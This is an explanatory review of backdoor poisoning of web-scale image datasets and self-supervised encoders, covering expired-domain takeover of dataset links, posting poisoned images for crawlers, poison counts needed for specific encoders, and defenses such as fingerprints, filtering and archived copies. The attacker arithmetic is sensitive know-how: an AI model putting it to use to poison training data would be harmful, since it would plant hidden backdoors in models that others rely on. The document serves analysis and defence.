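No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the count of expired domains. A later measurement covers part of DataComp, a project built on a list of 12.8 billion image addresses. *LEMoN* (2024), a paper on finding mismatched captions, reports that 78% of a 12.8-million-image sample was still available in November 2024. This figure doesn't show how many domains had expired.

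We can't tell from that figure how many addresses an attacker could take over, because a link can fail when a site deletes a single picture, and a working link can return the wrong picture. *LEMoN* found captions that no longer fit because the picture had changed after the list's makers recorded it.

People still download images from old lists of links. *Theia* (2026) describes a program that collected 100,000 pictures from Incidents1M, a list of disaster images, and replaced every dead link with another from the list. The program checks that each file arrives complete, but a complete file may not contain the picture originally listed.

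### Looking for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues also searched for signs that someone had already used this method. They looked for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and whose images had changed too.

The original files were available for CC3M. Among domains with more than ten pictures, comparing the current pictures with the originals by appearance turned up one suspicious domain, owned by a speculator who returned an advertisement in place of every picture. An exact file comparison flagged two more domains, but both still had their original owners. The domains' records had lapsed, and the sites had saved the pictures in a new form.

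For LAION-400M, the team found that 183 million pictures, about 45% of the list, had changed by August 2022. They checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and found nothing malicious. This search was less reliable than the one on CC3M because they had only the embeddings of the original pictures. If an attacker had saved a picture, added a faint trigger and put it back, its new embedding might have been too similar to the original for the picture to count as changed. The team also left most of the 4.2 million domains with changed pictures unchecked.

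### The old picture's category

An attacker who controls a web address can put any picture there. If the old picture showed a kitchen, the new one can show a Rottweiler with a trigger, or a composite of a Rottweiler and a trigger. An attacker who wants a Rottweiler backdoor therefore needs Rottweiler pictures but doesn't have to find addresses that used to show Rottweilers. This is a large advantage over an attacker who can only add triggers to pictures already in a dataset and is limited by what they show.

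Whether $1,000 would buy enough addresses depends on whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisons or a fixed share of the collection. Many laboratory attacks used about 650 poisons. $1,000 was enough to control more addresses than that on all but the two smallest lists, and more than 350 times as many on LAION-2B-en. But the same attacks poisoned 0.5–1% of the collection, and $1,000 would buy 0.5% of the addresses only on FaceScrub. When Saha and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of ImageNet-1k, their attack succeeded only 2% of the time. Among lists with more than a million addresses, $1,000 would buy even 0.1% only on COYO-700M, Conceptual 12M and VGG Face.

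### When training uses captions

Most of these lists pair images with captions, which the attacker can't change because they are part of the list. This matters for CLIP-like encoders, which learn by matching pictures to captions. To test whether the attack could still work, Carlini and colleagues chose ten ImageNet categories, such as apple, and for each one found 1,000 image addresses on cheap expired domains with captions that named the category. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced each category's 1,000 pictures with a single unrelated picture, then trained a CLIP model on the result. For six of the ten categories, the model gave the unrelated picture the chosen label.

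In the same training run, they replaced pictures whose captions the dataset marked as unsafe. This made an image filter reject nine of ten harmless pictures. Each attack used 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. (An appendix gives a figure ten times too small.)

In these experiments, the old picture's category mattered, at least indirectly, because the attacker needed captions that named the target. Image-only training removes that restriction, but it also removes the captions that linked the new picture to the target's name. An image-only poison has to create that link through its own content, and published attacks of that kind used poison rates hundreds or thousands of times higher, even when Liu and colleagues targeted a single photo. The success with 0.00025% is therefore poor evidence that so few poisons could plant a backdoor in an image-only encoder. It also involved single pictures,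 not a trigger that works on any picture.

### Encoders that use the lists without the captions

Developers train image-only encoders on lists made for captioned training. In *Franca*, Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues (2025) trained the larger versions of their encoder on 599 million images from LAION-COCO, without captions. LAION-COCO is a subset of LAION-2B-en. If expired domains were as common in it as in LAION-2B-en, $1,000 would have bought control of about 60,000 of its images. That is far more than 650, but a poison rate of 0.5% would require three million images, more than the 1.7 million we would expect on all its expired domains.

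An attacker also needs to know which addresses the victim will use. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes encoders trained on two billion images from MetaCLIP, another captioned collection. Venkataramanan and colleagues classify this collection as public but not downloadable, so an outsider may not be able to look up its addresses. DINOv2's makers collected their own web images, and an attacker can't replace DINOv3's Instagram pictures by buying an expired outside domain. Later changes also don't affect a company that already has an old copy of a public list's images.

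A private crawler can still reach an expired domain through links on old pages. For *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) collected image addresses from web snapshots made between 2014 and 2022. They found about 88 billion pairs of addresses and captions, tried to download the images for about 40 billion, and succeeded for 16.8 billion. Some of the links were years old by then, so someone could have taken over a domain before the first download, but they could not have known whether the team would try its addresses.

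### Filters that saw the old picture

Filtering may help or hinder the attacker, depending on when it happens. DataComp gives users a file of scores and embeddings that its makers calculated from the pictures they downloaded, and its standard filters use this file to decide which pictures to keep. If someone replaces a picture later, the filter still uses the old one's data and may let the new one through unchecked. But an address whose old picture failed the filter is useless to the attacker, however good the new picture is. Face blurring also relies on the old picture, because the download program uses face positions recorded in the file. A replacement picture would be blurred wherever the old face was, possibly on top of the trigger.

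Some developers filter pictures after downloading them. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how DINOv2's developers computed embeddings of their web images, removed near-duplicates, and kept pictures that resembled those in trusted collections such as ImageNet. This filtering would probably remove hundreds of nearly identical composites, but it might keep varied pictures of Rottweilers, since ImageNet contains many.

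Captions can also matter again at this stage, even if the encoder isn't trained on them. A developer might recalculate how well each downloaded picture fits its caption and discard the worst matches. A Rottweiler at an address with the caption "modern kitchen" would probably be discarded. The attacker would then need addresses whose captions mention dogs, which would leave far fewer to choose from.

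### Image fingerprints

The makers of a list can protect later users by publishing a hash of each image, a short code computed from the file. The download program recomputes the hash and discards any image whose hash doesn't match the published one. With a method such as SHA-256, an attacker can't feasibly make a different file with the same hash.

Requiring each picture to match its original fingerprint stops later replacements but also discards many harmless pictures. When Carlini and colleagues compared CC3M's original files from 2018 with a new download in 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million were unchanged. The requirement would therefore discard 62% of the available pictures. Websites often resize pictures or save them in a new format, and either change alters the fingerprint.

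*RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a collection of German academic web pages and PDFs, reports a similar loss for documents. Of the PDFs that could still be downloaded in August 2026, 56% were identical to the archived files. These identical copies made up only 23% of all the PDFs sought.

Losing two thirds of the pictures is a serious problem for a dataset of three million. It may matter less to a developer who starts with billions and plans to discard most of them. A third of DataComp's 12.8 billion pictures is about 4.3 billion, more than twice as many as DINOv3 used.

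A perceptual fingerprint stays almost the same when someone resizes a picture, so checking it would keep more of the pictures that had only been resized. COYO-700M includes such fingerprints. But Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match the original's fingerprint, so the check offers little protection against deliberate replacement.

### What the maintainers did

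Before the study, only FaceScrub and PubFig came with exact fingerprints, and most popular programs for downloading them ignored the fingerprints. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten original datasets. Six of the datasets now have SHA-256 fingerprints: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Gadre and colleagues included fingerprints in DataComp from the start, citing the risk of poisoning. The three other 2023 datasets in the table had no fingerprints, although they came out after Carlini and colleagues first published their findings.

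Carlini and colleagues also added a fingerprint check to *img2dataset*, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. According to its documentation, the check is off by default and is recommended for users who want to be "extra safe", though some good pictures fail it.

Conference reviewers of Carlini and colleagues' paper objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing. The team replied that every large dataset from the previous decade lacked these protections, and that many people prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. The default setting in *img2dataset* seems to support their second point.

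A less wasteful check might discard a changed picture only if its domain has also changed owners. In CC3M, the team's search for this combination flagged three domains with more than ten pictures each, so the check would probably discard far fewer than 1.8 million pictures. It would miss an attacker who broke into a website without taking over its domain, and it would require looking up the ownership records of millions of domains.

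Fingerprints also can't help if the makers of the list downloaded a poisoned picture. The fingerprint would then match the poisoned picture, and users might reject the original if it came back. Gupta and Passerone propose a detector that examines the pictures themselves, so it could in principle catch the poison. They tested it on 176,200 images and three kinds of attack, so its value here depends on whether it recognizes triggers unlike those it was trained on.

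Some maintainers avoid the problem by storing copies of the images. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a collection of about 12 million images whose maintainers do this, partly because other people can change what a web link returns. Users get the archived images, and no image is lost when a website resizes it. Copyright is less of an obstacle for these maintainers because they chose public-domain images, but most web images are not in the public domain.

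## Posting images of a category for a crawler to collect

An attacker who controls none of the addresses on a victim's list can still post pictures on public websites and hope that a crawler, a program that gathers files from the web, collects them. Saha and colleagues described this route in 2021 and suggested that several people could post together on a site such as Instagram to increase the number of poisons. Whether the attack would work depends on where the makers of encoders get their pictures, and on how many clean pictures of the target category they collect along with the poisons.

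### Where image-only collections come from

The makers of the largest image-only encoders have mostly taken their training images from Instagram and archives of crawled web pages. Facebook's SEER encoder is the closest match to Saha and colleagues' scenario. Goyal, Caron and colleagues trained it on a billion random public Instagram pictures from outside the European Union (*Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild*, 2021). They didn't filter the pictures by hashtag or remove duplicates, and they refreshed the collection every 90 days.

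Later collectors have been more selective. For *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) took image links from web pages in a public archive, left out unsafe and restricted domains, and ended up with 1.2 billion different images. They then typically kept the four web images most similar to each image in a large trusted collection. For *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, which had already passed the platform's content moderation.

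Two encoders from 2026 also rely on selection. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used an in-house pool of about two billion web pictures for LingBot-Vision and didn't name the websites. *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder from the carmaker Xpeng that learns by imitating several existing encoders, so it isn't purely self-supervised. The table also includes Web-DINO, the encoder family from *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*.

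| Encoder | Source of the web pictures | Gathered | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEER (2021) | random public Instagram pictures | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| DINOv2 (2023) | a public archive of crawled web pages | 1.2 billion | 142 million |
| Web-DINO (2025) | 15 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public web archive | – | 2 billion |
| DINOv3 (2025) | public Instagram posts | 17 billion | 1.689 billion |
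| LingBot-Vision (2026) | undisclosed in-house pool | 2 billion | 161 million |
| IronViT (2026) | open image collections and web documents | 85.5 million | 40 million |

Several of these teams also added ready-made datasets such as ImageNet, which nobody can extend by posting pictures online.

Collectors have a good reason to select from the images they gather. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues trained one test encoder on their raw pool and another on their final mixture, then built classifiers on both. On ImageNet, accuracy was 84.8% with the raw pool and 87.2% with the mixture. On iNaturalist, which covers thousands of wild species, it was 70.1% and 87.0%. Duplicate removal and similarity-based selection can change how many posted pictures end up in the training set. Siméoni and colleagues sorted their pool into 200 million small clusters and kept an average of about eight pictures per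 cluster.

### Getting the pictures and getting them collected

An attacker can easily find pictures of a category, even a rare one. For *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues built a test set of 290 concepts that rarely appear in captioned web collections, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They downloaded 130,000 pictures from the web, about 450 per concept, and checked them by hand. Composite attacks need far fewer, because they can turn three pictures into hundreds of poisons.

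Image generators can supply more images of the category. *PolyGen* (2026) describes training vision-language models entirely on generated pictures, starting from 100 million generated captions. But generators have been least reliable for the rarest subjects. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that DALL-E 3 and SD-XL both failed to draw a night snake when asked. Newer generators probably do better, but an attacker who doesn't know what a night snake looks like can't easily check the result.

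Getting the pictures collected is harder. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker usually has to guess which parts of the web someone will collect.

A second attack, which Carlini and colleagues call "frontrunning", relies on a public schedule. The attacker edits Wikipedia articles just before they are copied into an official snapshot. The snapshots go through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate to the minute when each one will be copied. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the bad version. None of the image collections in the table came with a public schedule that would allow this attack.

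An attacker can get some help from what encoder developers publish about their data sources. Meta, formerly Facebook, used Instagram for SEER and again for DINOv3, so an attacker might guess that it will do so again. Common Crawl publishes its archives, so anyone can look up the sites it has visited. But developers publish these descriptions after training is over, so they can only suggest where the next collection will come from. Fu and colleagues describe an in-house pool, which gives no indication of where later images will come from.

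Random selection alone would not be a serious obstacle. Suppose that a collector keeps one picture in ten, roughly the proportion for DINOv3, and draws each one independently. An attacker with 6,500 pictures in the pool would then almost always end up with between 580 and 720 in the collection. The bigger risk is that an attacker who posts everything in one place could lose all the pictures to a single rule. Goyal and colleagues left out the whole European Union, and Oquab and colleagues left out whole domains. The proportion kept also does not measure how many of Instagram's pictures entered the pool of 17 billion.

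### Adding pictures instead of replacing them

Laboratory attacks that mark half of a category's pictures also remove half of its clean ones, whereas someone who posts pictures online leaves all the clean ones in place. If the collection has c clean pictures of a category and the attacker wants poisons to make up a share s of it, the number of poisons required is

$$p = \frac{s}{1-s}\,c$$

Poisoning a share s of a category's pictures takes s × c poisons if the attacker marks existing pictures, where c is the number of clean pictures of the category before the attack. Adding pictures instead takes twice as many poisons for a 50% share and ten times as many for a 90% share. Adding pictures cannot bring the share to 100%, the share used in BLTO's tests on ImageNet-100, unless the collection has no clean pictures of the category.

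For poisons to make up half of a category, an attacker would have to add as many of them as there are clean pictures. One patient person could post 1,000 poisons to match a category with 1,000 clean pictures. Matching a category with a million would take a large operation, even though the poisons would make up only 0.1% of a collection of a billion pictures.

### How common categories are in web collections

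Most categories are closer to the rare end. Udandarao and colleagues took 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests for image models and counted how often each appeared in collections of captioned images used to train models. They counted an image and its caption only if the caption named the concept and an image-tagging program also detected it in the picture. More than two thirds of the concepts had an almost negligible frequency relative to the size of the collections.

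*Nightshade* (2023) reports that in LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million pictures, "night" appears in 0.22% of captions, or about 1.3 million, and "sculpture" in 0.032%, or about 190,000. Parashar and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-2B for the names of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, including synonyms, and found 400 million matches, an average of 400,000 per category. That figure is too high because it includes captions that use a name in another sense, such as "tiger shark" for "tiger". They removed those captions in a later step.

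Categories can also differ widely from the average. Parashar and colleagues examined statistics for MetaCLIP, the captioned collection that supplied Web-DINO's pictures. Its makers had searched for 500,000 phrases and kept at most 20,000 pictures for each. The phrases averaged about 1,200 pictures each, but more than half had fewer than 50. These included "tailed frog", "poke bonnet" (a kind of hat) and "gyromitra" (a fungus).

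The next table applies some of these frequencies to a collection of a billion pictures. The rows without a name are invented examples.

| Category | Clean pictures, and poisons needed for a half share | Share reached with 650 poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Very rare | 50 | 93% |
| Rare | 1,000 | 39% |
| Sculpture | 320,000 | 0.2% |
| Common | 1 million | 0.06% |
| Night | 2.2 million | 0.03% |

An attacker can't count the pictures in a private collection, but a public one may be a good enough guide to how common each category is. Udandarao and colleagues compared how often concepts appeared in four captioned collections, gathered and filtered in different ways. The correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. This suggests that concepts are unevenly distributed on the web itself, and that any collection made from it will have a similar distribution.

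*Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022), a later paper on SEER, describes random Instagram pictures as centered on people, so snakes and fungi could be even rarer there than on the web as a whole, and clothes and food more common.

Caption counts are also an imperfect measure of what the pictures show. Udandarao and colleagues found no shared concept between the picture and its caption in 5–36% of pairs, depending on the collection. An image-only encoder learns from a night scene whether or not the caption mentions the night, so the number of clean pictures could be much higher than the number of matching captions.

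It isn't obvious which clean pictures to count, either. The Nightshade paper also gives frequencies that include captions with related words, which raises the figure for "sculpture" from 0.032% to 0.98%, or from 320,000 to 9.8 million in a billion pictures. If clean pictures of related things weaken a backdoor, an attacker might need far more poisoned pictures than the lower count suggests.

The rare categories that take the least effort to attack have two disadvantages for the attacker. Few classifiers will use them. A mushroom identification app might include gyromitra, but hardly anyone needs to recognize poke bonnets. Models also tend to learn rare categories less well, which can make it harder to link a trigger to them. For the largest model trained on LAION-400M in Udandarao and colleagues' tests, average accuracy was 59% for concepts with one to ten matching pictures and 77% for those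 with 1,000 to 10,000. That model had to connect pictures with names, which an image-only encoder doesn't do, so the result may not carry over to such encoders. The poisoned images also show the rare category, so they would make up for some of the missing pictures.

### Share, number or rate

Researchers have not yet settled whether a backdoor's success depends on the poisons' share of the category, their absolute number, or their fraction of the whole collection. The rare category in the table needs fewer poisons than the common one only if success depends on their share of the category. If 650 poisons were enough for any category, both would need the same number, and if the attack needed 0.5% of the whole collection, both would need about five million.

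A direct test would keep the target category and its poisons fixed, add increasing numbers of pictures of other things, and train the same classifier each time. A drop in the attack's success would mean that the poisons' fraction of the whole collection matters. A second series could replace some of the other pictures with clean pictures of the target, which would lower the poisons' share of the target category without changing their fraction of the collection. Saha and colleagues' run on the full ImageNet comes closest to the first test, but it also changed the classifier's categories.

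Laboratory tests also train the encoder on each poison many more times than large-scale training does. These tests commonly make 200 passes through the collection, so 650 poisons appear 130,000 times in total. SEER trained for about 122,000 steps with 8,192 images each, or a billion images in total, so it used each image about once. DINOv3's main training stage took a million steps with 4,096 images each, or roughly two uses per web image. LingBot-Vision used each image about ten times.

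If the number of appearances matters, an attacker would need about 130,000 poisons for SEER, 60,000 for DINOv3 and 14,000 for LingBot-Vision to match the laboratory experiments. These figures may be somewhat too high, because each appearance gives the encoder more chances to match crops than in the laboratory. SEER's training program cuts six crops from a picture each time and DINOv3's cuts ten, while the usual laboratory methods cut two.

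By the same arithmetic, a category's share of the files can differ greatly from its share of the training. A tenth of DINOv3's training steps used only pictures from ImageNet-1k, so each of those pictures appeared about 320 times. ImageNet-1k has around 1,300 Rottweilers. If they were the only clean Rottweilers in the collection, an attacker who added 1,000 poisoned ones would have 43% of the Rottweiler files. But the clean ones would appear in training about 416,000 times and the poisoned ones about 2,200 times, or only 0.5% of the total. For categories that are in ImageNet, posting pictures may therefore achieve much less than the number of files suggests.

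Limits on common categories also affect number and share differently. *PolyGen* gives the rule behind MetaCLIP's balancing. If a phrase matches more pictures than a limit t, the program keeps each one with probability

$$\frac{t}{\text{number of matching pictures}}$$

and otherwise keeps them all. Suppose that t is 20,000 and that a phrase matches a million clean pictures. An attacker who adds 1,000 poisons would end up with about 20. An attacker who adds a million would end up with about 10,000, but these would still be half of the pictures kept for that phrase. The limit greatly reduces the number of poisons and leaves their share unchanged, so how much it protects the encoder depends on which of the two matters. It gives no protection to phrases with fewer than 20,000 matches, and most phrases are well below that.

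### Artists, generated pictures and real attacks

The best-known example of people deliberately posting altered pictures for AI developers to collect involves Nightshade, a tool for artists who object to the use of their work in training. It changes a picture in ways that are hard to see, so that a text-to-image model trained on it learns to connect a word with the wrong thing. Its inventors reason that an attacker only has to outweigh the pictures for one word, not the whole collection. In LAION-Aesthetic, more than 92% of concepts were each linked to less than 0.2% of the pictures, even counting related words.

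The same reasoning would apply to a backdoor if its success depends on the poisons' share of the category. But Nightshade relies on captions, which image-only training doesn't use, and it damages what a model learns about a word instead of planting a trigger. The number of people who have downloaded the tool would also be weak evidence of how many poisoned images reach training collections, because someone can download it and never post a picture, and a posted picture may never be collected.

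Generated pictures have also become prominent in image searches for some subjects, such as baby peacocks in 2024. Nobody was trying to poison an encoder, but this suggests that newly posted pictures can crowd out photographs of a narrow subject. However, search engines choose and rank what they show, so the proportion of generated pictures on a results page may be very different from the proportion in a training collection. These pictures also have no shared trigger, and neither their spread nor Nightshade is an example of a backdoored encoder.

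In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. That is weak evidence that none had happened, because hardly anyone could have noticed one. Saha and colleagues were sure that nobody had checked SEER's billion pictures for poisons, and an encoder with a backdoor performs normally on ordinary pictures. Researchers who build detectors still have to make their own poisoned pictures. Gupta and Passerone, who see unvetted web sources as an opening for poisoning, did so for their 2026 tests.
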